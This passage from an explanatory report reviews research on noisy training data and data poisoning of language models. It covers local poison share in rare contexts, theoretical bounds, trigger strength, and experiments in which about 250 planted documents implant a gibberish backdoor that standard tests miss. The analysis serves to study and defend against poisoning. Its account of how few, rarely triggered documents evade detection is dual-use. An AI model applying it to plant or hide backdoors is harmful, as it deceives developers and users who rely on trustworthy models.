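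They also tested whether the models' internal features were still useful. They froze each model, trained a small classifier on top of it, and averaged the accuracy over four tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review.

| Noise in pretraining | Accuracy with a linear classifier | Accuracy with a small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| 1% random tokens | 71.3% | 71.6% |
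| 5% random tokens | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| 20% random tokens | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| 5% "Gaussian" tokens | 69.8% | 71.1% |

Ru and colleagues warn that random noise can cut accuracy by 1.5%, but they base this only on the last row. For "Gaussian" noise, they drew token numbers from a bell curve around the middle of the vocabulary, so about 95% of the noise came from 2,000 of the 50,000 tokens (own calculation). Most of the drop occurred on one task, and it disappeared when the classifier was a small neural network. Yet the model trained on Gaussian noise had a lower loss on clean text than the one trained on the same amount of ordinary random noise. Judging by loss alone would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order for some uses.

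### Why gibberish interferes so little

Ru and colleagues' explanation assumes disjoint support, meaning that clean text never begins the way gibberish does. Under that assumption, the two kinds of text never give the model conflicting targets for the same prediction, so they compete only for its limited capacity.

That competition is lopsided. Let $p_c$ be the probability that a cleanly trained model typically gives to the right token in clean text, and $p_n$ the same for noise. Suppose that moving some capacity to the noise lowers $p_c$ by $\delta$ and raises $p_n$ by only $\delta/k$. With a noise share of ε, a small move lowers the overall training loss only if

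$$\varepsilon\, p_c > (1-\varepsilon)\, k\, p_n .$$

Random tokens are nearly impossible to predict, so $k$ is very large. With 50,000 equally likely tokens, $p_n$ is about 1/50,000 and $k$ is at least on the order of 50,000, so $k\,p_n$ is about 1. Because $p_c$ is below 1, the move would be worthwhile only if more than half the corpus were noise (own calculation, ignoring constant factors). If this is right, the 1% rise in loss comes from limited training and would fade with more training.

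The assumption fits garbled pages and foreign languages. Ru and colleagues use it to explain why French text doesn't ruin a model's English. The assumption fits most spam poorly, because a page selling vitamins begins much like an honest page about vitamins. It also fails for errors inside otherwise good documents.

### When noise breaks the training run

Noise inside documents can make training diverge, which is worse than a 1% rise in loss. When training diverges, the loss jumps well above its best value and stays there. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, inserted random tokens between the real ones and counted how often this happened. They trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters and repeated each setting with 20 random seeds. None of the runs on clean data diverged.

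Noise drawn from only five different tokens made many more runs diverge than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary, although the choice of those five hardly mattered. Real noise often has a narrow range too. Hash codes, for example, consist only of digits and a few letters. Deeper models were also more likely to diverge. In the worst case, a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in three of 20 runs (15%) with just 5% noise.

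This doesn't contradict Ru and colleagues, who used a small model and noise from the whole vocabulary, but it limits how far their reassuring result extends. But Zhang and colleagues chose the most damaging noise they could find and left out a common stabilising technique, so 15% is not a forecast for a commercial run. A diverged run is also hard to miss, and they could distinguish it from the failure caused by too high a learning rate by checking the largest scores inside the model's attention layers. Divergence is therefore an expense for the developer, and an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have little reason to aim for it.

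The length of training also affects how much noise harms a model. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced whole training sequences with random tokens and tested a 1-billion-parameter model on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage. Perplexity rose from 113.7 with clean data to 130.0 with 5% noise and 159.7 with 15%. At 15% noise, loss was about 7% higher than with clean data, a far larger rise than Ru and colleagues saw with 20% noise. But this model trained on only about 1.6 billion tokens, or 1.6 per parameter, compared with the 20 recommended by the Chinchilla rule (own calculations), so every sequence lost to noise hurt its performance.

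### Converting noise into lost data

Losing text to noise suggests a common unit for these results. The effective sample size is the amount of clean data that would be as informative as the noisy data. The textbook case is a yes-or-no label that is wrong with probability $\eta$, whatever the example. Write yes as +1 and no as −1. If the true labels for some kind of example average $m$, the noisy ones average $(1-2\eta)m$. The signal shrinks by that factor while the random scatter around it doesn't, and the sample needed to detect a signal grows with the inverse square of its size. So $n$ noisy examples are worth

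$$n_{\text{eff}} = (1-2\eta)^2\, n$$

clean ones. With 20% of labels flipped, 36% of the data is left. Someone who could find the wrong labels and delete them would keep 80%, so most of the cost comes from not knowing which labels are wrong. The developer can make up for it with 2.8 times as much data (own calculation). As long as $\eta$ is below one half, there is no error floor.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, carried this idea over to language models. They added a quality score $Q$ to the Chinchilla formula, where $Q$ is the fraction of undamaged samples:

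$$L(N,D,Q) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}}.$$

To fit it, they trained a small eight-layer model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web corpus. They damaged between 0% and 50% of the samples by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones, and trained three copies of the model for each combination of dataset size and damage level. In a similar experiment on English-to-German translation, they blanked out half the tokens in each damaged sentence pair. For language modelling, the fitted exponents were about 0.40 for $\beta$ and 0.39 to 0.40 for $\gamma$. For translation, $\beta$ was about 0.26 and $\gamma$ about 0.18.

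In Subramanyam and colleagues' formula for language modelling, effective data falls roughly in proportion to quality. The last term can be rewritten with $D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma} = (D\,Q^{\gamma/\beta})^{\beta}$, so effective data is $D\,Q^{\gamma/\beta}$. The exponent $\gamma/\beta$ is about 1 for language modelling and 0.7 for translation (own calculation). Subramanyam and colleagues instead conclude from $\gamma$ being below 1 that models lose effective data more slowly than quality, which doesn't follow for language modelling. A web corpus with 20% damaged samples is then worth about 80% of a clean one, so the damaged samples contributed almost nothing, even though half of their tokens were intact. The 80% is still much better than the 36% in the textbook case, probably because a random token among thousands rarely looks like a plausible alternative.

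Damaging 20% of the samples raises the loss less as the corpus grows. By the fitted formula, the increase is about 2.0% at 100 million tokens, 0.9% at 1 billion and 0.4% at 10 billion (own calculation). The formula has no term for a floor, so it couldn't have been used to detect one, but it fitted the data well across that range.

If the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted had contained only random tokens, then by the same conversion the 260-billion-token corpus would have lost the equivalent of 420,000 tokens. No evaluation could detect a loss that small, so any measurable harm the 250 documents do must come from what they have in common.

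### Real junk and the case against filtering

Random tokens are a crude substitute for a web crawl. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much of a real crawl passes five standard filters, using a Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion tokens of text from before 2023.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
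| No heavy repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The standard pipelines thus discard between 87% and 98% of the crawl, but not all of that is noise. The language filter alone removes 72%, much of it presumably good text in other languages, and deduplication also removes copies of good pages.

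To test whether the discarded text does harm, Mohri and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they took 670 million tokens at random from the pool, applied each filter, and trained on what was left for as many passes as gave the best result. They scored each model by its average loss on three collections of cleaner text. The smallest model nearly always scored better with filtered text. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the unfiltered text did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions, given enough training. Part of the reason must be that strict filtering leaves very little to learn from at this scale. DCLM-Baseline keeps about 14 million of the 670 million tokens (own calculation).

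Mohri and colleagues then deliberately added two kinds of junk to the pool, strings of invented words and extra web pages with their words in random order. With the invented words, the larger the model, the closer it came to the loss it reached without junk. Shuffled pages hurt small models but helped larger ones, even when the junk was twice the size of the original pool. Shuffled text still shows which words appear together, such as "Paris" and "France". The only lasting damage they found was to predictions at the very start of a document, before the model can tell whether the page is shuffled, which is where the disjoint-support argument implies it should be.

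Their larger experiments compared unfiltered text with RefinedWeb for pools of up to 10 billion tokens. A model of 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over the smallest pool before unfiltered text gave better results, but about ten passes over the largest. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that unfiltered text would give better results at around $10^{30}$ operations. They put the largest current pretraining runs near $5\times10^{26}$, or 1/2,000 of that. The extrapolation also covers a 24,000-fold increase in pool size (own calculations), so the exact figure is not very reliable.

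At current training budgets, filtering still improves models. In *TBDFiltering*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) trained models of 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each, with and without a filter that uses a language model to judge clusters of similar documents. The filter raised scores on eight benchmarks by a relative 1% to 5%. Their "unfiltered" baselines were C4, The Pile and FineWeb, which other developers had already cleaned, so the gain from filtering a raw crawl would likely be larger. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports the same tendency for German, where several passes over a small, good subset beat one pass over a larger, less filtered mixture.

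These findings are compatible because they concern different resources. Ordinary junk wastes computing power and the capacity of small models, but a developer can recover most of the loss by spending more. An assessor can fairly estimate that the junk left in a cleaned corpus lowers a modest-sized model's benchmark scores by a few per cent.

Mohri and colleagues expect false statements that appear in the same contexts as true ones to do harm at any scale. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn it. They looked for such errors by matching web pages to questions from a standard knowledge test and asking a language model whether each page supported or contradicted the right answer. For astronomy questions, they found an average of 2.03 supporting pages and 0.14 contradicting ones, and the ratio was similar or better in the other three subjects. The check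 was brief and covered only textbook topics.

### Mistakes that point the same way

Scattered errors mostly cancel out, but many pages can share the same mistake without anyone planning it, for instance because they copied it from one source or because the same language model wrote them.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, show how even a small amount of this can put a floor under the error. "Model collapse" is the name for the decline of models that train on the output of other models. In their simplest setting, a learner fits a linear regression with $d$ features to $n$ examples. Most examples follow the true coefficients $w_1$. A fraction $p$ is synthetic and follows slightly wrong coefficients $w_2$. When data is plentiful, the fitted coefficients end up close to the weighted average

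$$\hat w \approx (1-p)\,w_1 + p\,w_2 = w_1 + p\,(w_2 - w_1),$$

so they are off by a fraction $p$ of the gap. The expected squared error on real data is then about

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n} + p^2c^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the random scatter in the labels and $c^2$ measures how wrong the synthetic labels are. More data shrinks the first term and leaves the second alone. This is the origin of the striking claim that 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

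At 1%, though, the floor is only 0.0001 with $c = 1$. That is the same as the ε² floor for 1% Huber contamination, so a consistent mistake does damage of the same order of magnitude as the best-designed attack on an average.

The result also assumes that the synthetic share stays fixed as the data grows, that all the synthetic examples follow one wrong rule, and that their features look exactly like those of real examples, so the learner can't tell them apart. A language model, by contrast, can often recognise the kind of page it is processing and might learn the mistake only for that kind. Dohmatob and colleagues ran a language test by mixing children's stories from a small GPT-2 model into the collection that the model had learned from. Larger synthetic shares slowed the improvement from extra data. The researchers expected a plateau to follow but didn't report one, and they didn't show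 that 1% was enough for text.

Dohmatob and colleagues count any data that departs from the real distribution as synthetic, so their mathematics doesn't require a machine to have written the bad examples. The floor is therefore equally relevant to popular misconceptions and planted claims.

Replies to the theory of model collapse mostly change one of these assumptions. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) keeps the single wrong rule and confirms the floor for training on a mixture. It also proves that training in two stages removes the floor, but this only helps a developer who can separate the two kinds of data. *Model non-collapse* (2025) studies repeated estimation of a list of frequencies, where each round uses some samples generated from earlier estimates. If the share of real samples never falls towards zero, the estimates improve at the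 normal rate.

The difference seems to be whether synthetic text contains a persistent error or only leaves things out. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by much the same group, examined omission. Suppose that facts have a long tail, with the $i$-th most common one appearing in proportion to $i^{-\beta}$. A model that has seen $T_0$ examples will have learned roughly the $T_0^{1/\beta}$ most common facts, and its output contains nothing about the rest. For a million examples and $\beta = 1.5$, that is 10,000 facts (own calculation). A second model trained only on this output stops improving once it has learned those facts. If even a small fraction $\pi$ of its data is real, the plateau ends after about $T_0/\pi$ examples, after which the model's error falls as if only the real data counted. Omission thus reduces the effective sample size but, unlike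 a persistent error in the text, leaves no permanent floor on the model's error, at least when each question has one definite answer.

Experiments with larger language models also suggest that the type of synthetic text matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no degradation at foreseeable scales when the synthetic part of a mixture consisted of rephrased web pages, but synthetic textbooks often made models worse even when most of the mixture was natural text. *Position* (2025) argues that catastrophic collapse is unlikely because real data stays in the mixture and keeps accumulating, though it accepts that some rare content will disappear.

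### How much of the web is machine-written

The share of synthetic text is now far above 1%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The estimate includes human writing edited by AI and accounts for the detector's errors. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found lower shares in pages from Common Crawl. In its 2026 samples, about 10% of .com pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing, compared with 4.6% of .org pages and around 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The same method flagged 1.1% of .com pages from January 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it produces some false positives. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) reports that the share exceeds one third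 among pages published since ChatGPT's release.

The two estimates differ by more than a factor of two, probably because they use different cutoffs for what counts as AI text. If a quarter of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl contained AI text, that would be about 500 million pages (own calculation). Both estimates describe the web before filtering, so the share in a finished corpus may be higher or lower. The floor also depends on how often machine-written pages are wrong, and how often they are wrong in the same way, which neither estimate measures.

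How much error a campaign adds also depends on which mistakes are already common. In the linear model, suppose that 10% of the relevant examples already share a mistake, which gives an error floor of $0.01c^2$. A campaign that repeats the mistake in another 0.1% raises the floor to about $0.0102c^2$. This increase of $0.0002c^2$ is about 200 times what the same 0.1% would add in a clean corpus. A campaign that pushes in an unrelated direction adds only $0.000001c^2$, and one that pushes the opposite way reduces the error (own calculations). An assessor should therefore check how many pages already repeat a false claim before judging a campaign that spreads it.

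## Bound the harm in rare contexts and after a trigger

A poison share is an average over the whole corpus, but a model answers one prompt at a time. For a single prompt the more useful figure is the local share, the fraction of poisoned documents among all the training documents that contain the prompt's context. Suppose that the context appears in a fraction $q$ of clean documents and that the attacker puts it in every planted one. Then

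$$\text{local share} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,q}.$$

With 250 planted documents in a corpus of 155 million, ε is 0.00016%. The table gives the local share in that corpus and in one ten times larger (own calculation, assuming planted and clean documents have the same average length).

| How often clean documents contain the context | Clean documents that contain it | Local share of 250 planted documents | Local share in a corpus ten times larger |
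|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 155,000 | 0.16% | 0.016% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,550 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 1 in a million | 155 | 62% | 14% |
| 1 in 10 million | about 15 | 94% | 62% |
| Never | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Planted documents outnumber honest ones in any context rarer than the poison share. If honest writers never continue the context in the planted way, an ideal model assigns the planted continuation a probability equal to the local share. A developer who always picks the most likely continuation gets the planted one every time at a local share of 62% and never at 0.16%.

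Ordinary noise of the same volume, spread evenly over all contexts, would have a local share of 0.00016% in each. Aiming every document at the one-in-a-million context makes the local share there about 385,000 times as large (own calculation). In rare contexts, nearly all of a small campaign's power comes from this concentration.

As the last column shows, a fixed number of planted documents makes up a smaller share of a context when the corpus grows and honest writers keep using that context at the same rate. The planted share stays at 100% only for a string that clean text never contains.

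*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) provides some direct evidence that rarity helps an attacker. It reports that attacks on models that write short descriptions of program code succeed more often when the trigger is built on rare or unseen tokens. It attributes this to the models memorising rare tokens better. The local share would lead to the same result, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

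The formula treats each context as separate, but real models generalize across contexts. A model may treat a misspelled name much like the correct one, so unpoisoned documents without the exact string can still weaken the poison's effect. A high local share of poisoned documents also doesn't guarantee that a model of limited size and training learns the behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), 2,500 documents with a rare trigger string produced the planted behaviour on at most 1.4% of prompts.

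### Why average tests miss a backdoor

Standard tests miss a backdoor because their prompts don't contain the trigger. They are also likely to miss a rare context. If one in a million clean texts contains it, a benchmark of 10,000 questions that resemble those texts has only about a 1% chance of including it (own calculation).

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, point out that training accuracy doesn't reveal a backdoor either. In their example, an attacker adds a small mark to typical spam messages and labels them "not spam", and the trained filter fits those examples as well as the unpoisoned ones.

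Such a small campaign also doesn't visibly change the model's behaviour on clean text. In the smooth case that Halder and colleagues analyse, the factor ε² is about $3\times10^{-12}$ at a share of 0.00016% (own calculation). To find the backdoor, a defender has to test other inputs.

### Attacks on one chosen input

Learning theorists have studied a closely related problem called instance-targeted poisoning. The attacker wants the model to fail on one known test input, and changes part of the training set after reading it. Unlike a backdoor attacker, they do not change the test input.

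Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) show in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* that any class of rules learnable from clean data stays learnable under attack if the number of changed examples grows more slowly than the training set, so that the poisoned share tends to zero. A class is learnable in this sense if, whenever one of its rules is always right, enough data can make the error as small as desired. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the training set, the expected error can approach one on some problems.

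The positive result relies on voting. The developer splits the training data into many groups, trains a separate model on each, and takes the majority answer. Each planted document affects only one vote, so with 501 groups and 250 planted documents, at least 251 groups are clean. But if the corpus has 155 million documents, each group gets only about 309,000 of them, or roughly half a billion tokens (own calculation), which is far too little to train a good model with 13 billion parameters. Voting can therefore defeat a fixed number of planted documents in principle, but no developer is likely to accept models that much worse.

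Gao and colleagues also attacked several ordinary image classifiers. The more accurate models, including convolutional neural networks, were often easier to attack. Dropout on the inputs and a penalty on large weights, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, didn't help.

### Optimal error rates

The theory needs a measure of the learner's flexibility to determine how much error a fixed share of poison can cause. The usual measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of rules can label in every possible way. Rules that answer "yes" above some threshold on a line and "no" below it have VC dimension 1, because with two points they can never label the lower one "yes" and the upper one "no". Straight lines that divide a plane have VC dimension 3.

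Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, prove that if some rule in the class is always right, the best achievable error is

$$\Theta(d\,\varepsilon),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension and Θ means "equal up to constant factors". The error here is the fraction of test inputs that the attacker could spoil by targeting each one separately. It doesn't mean that one campaign spoils them all.

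The local share suggests where this rate comes from. If there are $d$ unrelated inputs, each with a frequency of about $\varepsilon$, the attacker has enough poison to overrule the honest examples of any one of them. Together, these inputs make up a fraction of about $d\varepsilon$ of the test inputs. Flexible learners are more exposed because they can treat more inputs as unrelated, so honest examples of one input don't protect another.

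Poisoning a small share of the data can do more harm when even the best rule sometimes errs. Suppose the training data contains a million tosses of a fair coin, and a learner predicts whichever side came up more often. The number of heads typically differs from half a million by about 500. An attacker who knows the next toss can therefore make the wrong side the majority by changing roughly 500 tosses, or 0.05% of the data (own calculation). This raises the learner's error rate from half the time to nearly every time. Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has some problem on which an attacker can at least double its error in this way.

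Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, show that a learner can avoid this by randomising. Their learner picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's training error rises. A few changed tosses then shift the odds slightly instead of reversing the prediction. The best achievable excess over the error of the best rule, up to logarithmic factors, is

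$$\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}.$$

The guarantee holds even if the attacker can see the learner's random numbers.

Chornomaz and colleagues' proof that nothing better is possible uses the same idea as the table above. There are $d$ coins, and each accounts for $1/d$ of the tosses. An attacker who uses the whole budget on one coin corrupts a fraction of about $d\varepsilon$ of that coin's tosses, which is about what the local-share formula gives for $q = 1/d$ when $d\varepsilon$ is small. The proof draws the coins' biases independently at random, so the learner cannot work out one coin's bias from the others.

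With $d = 1{,}000$ and a poison share of 0.00016%, the two rates are 0.16% and 4%, ignoring constants. They are useless as forecasts for a large language model, because the VC dimension of a large neural network is usually at least comparable to its number of parameters. With 13 billion parameters, multiplying by the same poison share gives about 20,000, while an error can't exceed 1 (own calculations). The results are better for explaining which inputs are at risk.

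### The lethal dose

A learner doesn't need the same amount of data for every input. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, use this to propose a limit for each input separately. Let $N$ be the size of the training set, and let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best possible learner gets the input right with some fixed probability. They conjecture that the amount of poison any defence can tolerate is at most of order

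$$\frac{N}{n}.$$

An attacker who inserts and removes about that many examples can reduce any learner to guessing on that input. In this setting, the attacker also knows the distribution of clean data.

Suppose a learner needs about $n$ examples to understand the question. If one example in $n$ is poisoned, a random draw of $n$ examples contains one poisoned example on average, so the learner can't count on getting $n$ clean ones. When a question takes fewer examples to understand, the learner can tolerate a larger share of poisoned data.

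Voting comes close to this limit. A developer can split the data into about $N/n$ groups of $n$ examples, each large enough to answer the question, and let the groups vote, so that an attacker has to corrupt a sizeable fraction of them. If the conjecture is right, no defence can beat voting by more than a constant factor, as long as the voters use the most data-efficient learner available. Wang and colleagues tried to make the voters more data-efficient by training them on altered copies of the images as well as the originals. This doubled the number of poisoned images that the vote could provably withstand on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and more than tripled it on a set of German traffic signs, with similar accuracy.

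They prove the conjecture only for a few artificial problems. In one, a learner must memorise the labels of $m$ unrelated, equally common inputs. In another, the inputs in each class are normally distributed. They also give a more general argument for the conjecture. If the total variation distance between two distributions is $\delta$, a learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ samples to tell them apart, while an attacker can turn one into the other by changing $\delta N$ samples.

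Souly and colleagues found that a nearly constant number of documents is enough to poison a model, whereas the conjectured limit rises with the size of the corpus. If $n$ were 1,000, the limit in a corpus of 155 million documents would be around 155,000. The finding doesn't refute the conjecture, because the limit applies to the best possible defence. Ordinary pretraining has no vote or other defence of this kind, so a model can fail with far fewer poisoned documents.

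The value of $n$ also depends on the context. If a model can learn the right answer only from documents that contain a given context, it needs about $1/q$ clean documents to come across one. The limit becomes

$$\frac{N}{n} \approx Nq,$$

which is the number of clean documents that contain the context. For the one-in-a-million row of the table that is 155, and it would be 1,550 in the larger corpus. For a string that clean text never contains, it is zero at any corpus size, so the dose has no reason to grow. The problem with $m$ unrelated inputs has exactly this structure, since each input has frequency $1/m$ and the tolerable poison is of order $N/m$.

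This is an interpretation of a conjecture, and it depends on what the model can learn from other text. For an obscure chemist's birthplace, only pages about the chemist are likely to help, so the limit does depend on how many of those pages there are. By contrast, a model could learn how to respond to a meaningless trigger phrase from ordinary text that never contains it, because the right behaviour is usually to carry on as if the phrase weren't there. Then $n$ might be small and the tolerable dose large. If so, the low count in the experiments is a result of how developers train models now, and a better learning procedure could raise it.

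### Backdoors and spare capacity

For triggers that lie outside the clean data, Manoj and Blum prove a result in which the poison count appears directly. They define a model class's memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which it can give arbitrary labels while still labelling the clean data correctly. If the class can memorise even one set of triggered inputs in this way, a number of poisoned examples of order

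$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{r}$$

is enough for a backdoor. Here $d$ is again the VC dimension, $r$ is the fraction of triggered inputs on which the attacker accepts failure, and $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails. The size of the clean training set doesn't appear. If the memorisation capacity is zero, no backdoor of this kind is possible.

For example, suppose a linear classifier takes inputs with 100 coordinates, but clean data only ever uses 60 of them. The weights on the other 40 don't affect clean predictions, so the classifier can learn a trigger that uses one of those 40 without changing any of them. If the clean data instead fills a solid region of the space, any change to the classifier's predictions on triggered inputs also changes its predictions on clean ones.

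Language models almost certainly have capacity to spare, and the number of token sequences that nobody has ever written is practically unlimited. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough for a fixed model as the corpus grows. But Souly and colleagues made the model larger along with the corpus, and $d$ grows with the model. With the parameter count of their largest model as $d$, the formula gives more than 13 billion poisoned examples (own calculation), but 250 were enough. The formula gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one, so it is consistent with this result, but it doesn't explain why larger models need no more poison. The theorem also assumes that the learner fits its training data perfectly, which pretraining doesn't do.

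A smaller experiment illustrates why the number of poisoned samples can be more informative than their share. At a poison share of 0.01%, the attacks in *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* never worked on two code models when they were trained on 10,000 samples, but did work when they were trained on 200,000. That share is one poisoned sample in the first case and 20 in the second (own calculation).

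Manoj and Blum's framework also offers a defense if a developer can list the kinds of change to an input that should never alter the answer. The developer trains the model to ignore all of those changes. If training succeeds, the model resists the backdoor. If the data contains enough poison, the model can't fit it while ignoring those changes, and the failure reveals the contamination. However, nobody has a complete list of harmless changes for web text.

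Many triggers are rare in clean data but not completely outside it. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, analyse triggers that move an input by a fixed amount, first for two-class problems and then for generative models. They find that success depends on the poison share, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of clean data. At a fixed size, a trigger works best in the direction where clean data thins out fastest. If clean data occupies only part of the space, as in the example with 60 coordinates, an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed. The local share applies here too, with the density of clean data near the triggered input replacing $q$.

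### How strong the trigger has to be

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, study the trade-off between the amount of poison and the strength of the trigger in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Clean inputs form two normally distributed clouds with opposite centres and the labels +1 and −1. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the +1 inputs, moves each a distance $\alpha$ (the trigger strength) in a fixed direction, and relabels them −1. Since the two classes start out equal in size, $\pi$ is twice the poison share of the whole dataset.

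The classifier is a single neuron,

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}\,(u^\top x)^2 + c,$$

and the sign of $f$ gives the predicted label. The direction $u$ is a feature that the neuron can detect, and β controls how strongly the neuron responds to it.

Without feature learning, β is zero and the classifier is linear. The poisoned examples tilt its weights by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered test input lies a further distance α along the tilted direction, so the push towards the wrong label is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. To keep the success rate constant as the poison shrinks, the attacker has to keep that product constant, which gives

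$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}.$$

With feature learning, $u$ turns towards the trigger. Fitting the poisoned data then gives β a size proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$, and the neuron multiplies β by the squared feature, which is another $\alpha^2$ on a triggered input. The push is now proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$, and

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}.$$

With 100 times less poison, the trigger has to be 10 times stronger without feature learning but only about 3.2 times stronger with it. An auditor who assumes a linear model would therefore overestimate how conspicuous a trigger must be. In both cases, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$, because the first-order effects on the two classes cancel. The attack success rate also has the same ceiling in both cases, about 98.5% for small amounts of poison when the clean classifier is 93% accurate (own calculation).

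Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant poison count in language models, and it does fit in one respect. With a fixed poison count, the poisoned share falls as the corpus grows, but under the fourth-root law the trigger has to strengthen only slowly to compensate. Souly and colleagues' largest corpus was about 22 times the size of their smallest, so the trigger would have to be about 2.2 times stronger, compared with 4.7 times in the linear case (own calculation).

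But the value is 2.2, not 1. In the theoretical model, a trigger of fixed strength needs a fixed share of poison, so the count would have to grow with the corpus. The count stays constant only if larger models also respond more strongly to the same phrase, and the theory doesn't establish that they do. More fundamentally, the theoretical model assumes that the classifier trains on infinite data. It includes a poison share but no poison count, so an assessor can't use it to judge whether 250 examples are enough.

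The variation of clean data along the trigger's direction may be more relevant. In the formulas, the necessary trigger strength is proportional to this variation (own calculation, for a trigger along a principal direction of the data). Seddik and Seddik describe the opposite relationship in their text, but the formulas agree with the other theories here. If clean text barely varies along the direction of an unused phrase, a weak trigger would be enough even at a very low poisoned share. That would fit a constant count better than the fourth-root law does, but it relies on a guess about how language models represent such phrases.

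The experiments are also very different from pretraining. Seddik and Seddik tested values of π of 1% and above, about 3,000 times higher than the equivalent in the largest language-model experiment (own calculation). Most of the tests described as using real data used random points with the same averages and correlations as real image collections. Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network, which needed a weaker trigger when its internal features could change during training than when they were frozen.

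They also simplify by setting $u$ to the best possible direction for detecting the trigger. When they trained the direction too, it reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum overlap. This seems to be a minor problem, because in their theory the fourth-root law applies once the overlap exceeds a fraction of about $\pi^{1/4}$ of the maximum, which is only about 4% at the shares in the language-model experiments (own calculation).

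### When a stronger trigger backfires

In Seddik and Seddik's model, the trigger is equally strong in training and at test time. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) fixes the strength at test time and varies it only in training. This suits physical triggers such as a sticker on a road sign, whose size is limited in the street but not in a training image. The paper studies linear classifiers and related models in which the number of features is comparable to the number of examples.

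The weight that the classifier learns to put on the trigger first rises with the training strength α and then falls. For squared loss, it follows

$$h(\alpha) \approx \frac{A\,\alpha}{B + C\,\alpha^2},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the data and the poison share, and the peak is at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to separate that a tiny weight is enough to classify them. At test time, the same tiny weight meets a weaker trigger and has little effect.

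At small poison shares, both $A$ and $C$ are proportional to the share. With 100 times less poison, the weight therefore peaks at a trigger about 10 times stronger, and the peak is about a tenth as high (own calculation). This is consistent with Seddik and Seddik's linear case, because when the test trigger is as strong as the training trigger, the push on a test input is $\alpha h(\alpha)$, which rises steadily towards a ceiling.

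Flynn and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% poison. The attack success rate again peaked when the training trigger was moderately strong. Accuracy on clean images kept rising as the trigger got stronger, because fitting the poisoned images interfered less with fitting the ordinary ones. High accuracy on clean data therefore doesn't show that the training trigger was weak.

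A phrase is either present in text or absent, so neither theory's α has an obvious equivalent. The closest may be how distinctly a model represents the phrase, which an attacker can't set directly. The peak found by Flynn and colleagues would be most relevant if users' prompts contained only part of the trigger, or a variant of it, because the trigger used in training would then be stronger than the one in the prompt.

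## Decide whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters

Manoj and Blum's bound suggests that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, while Seddik and Seddik's model implies that an attacker using a trigger of fixed strength needs a fixed share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues tested this directly in October 2025.

The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they repeated each setup with three random seeds. All the poisoned documents taught the gibberish backdoor.

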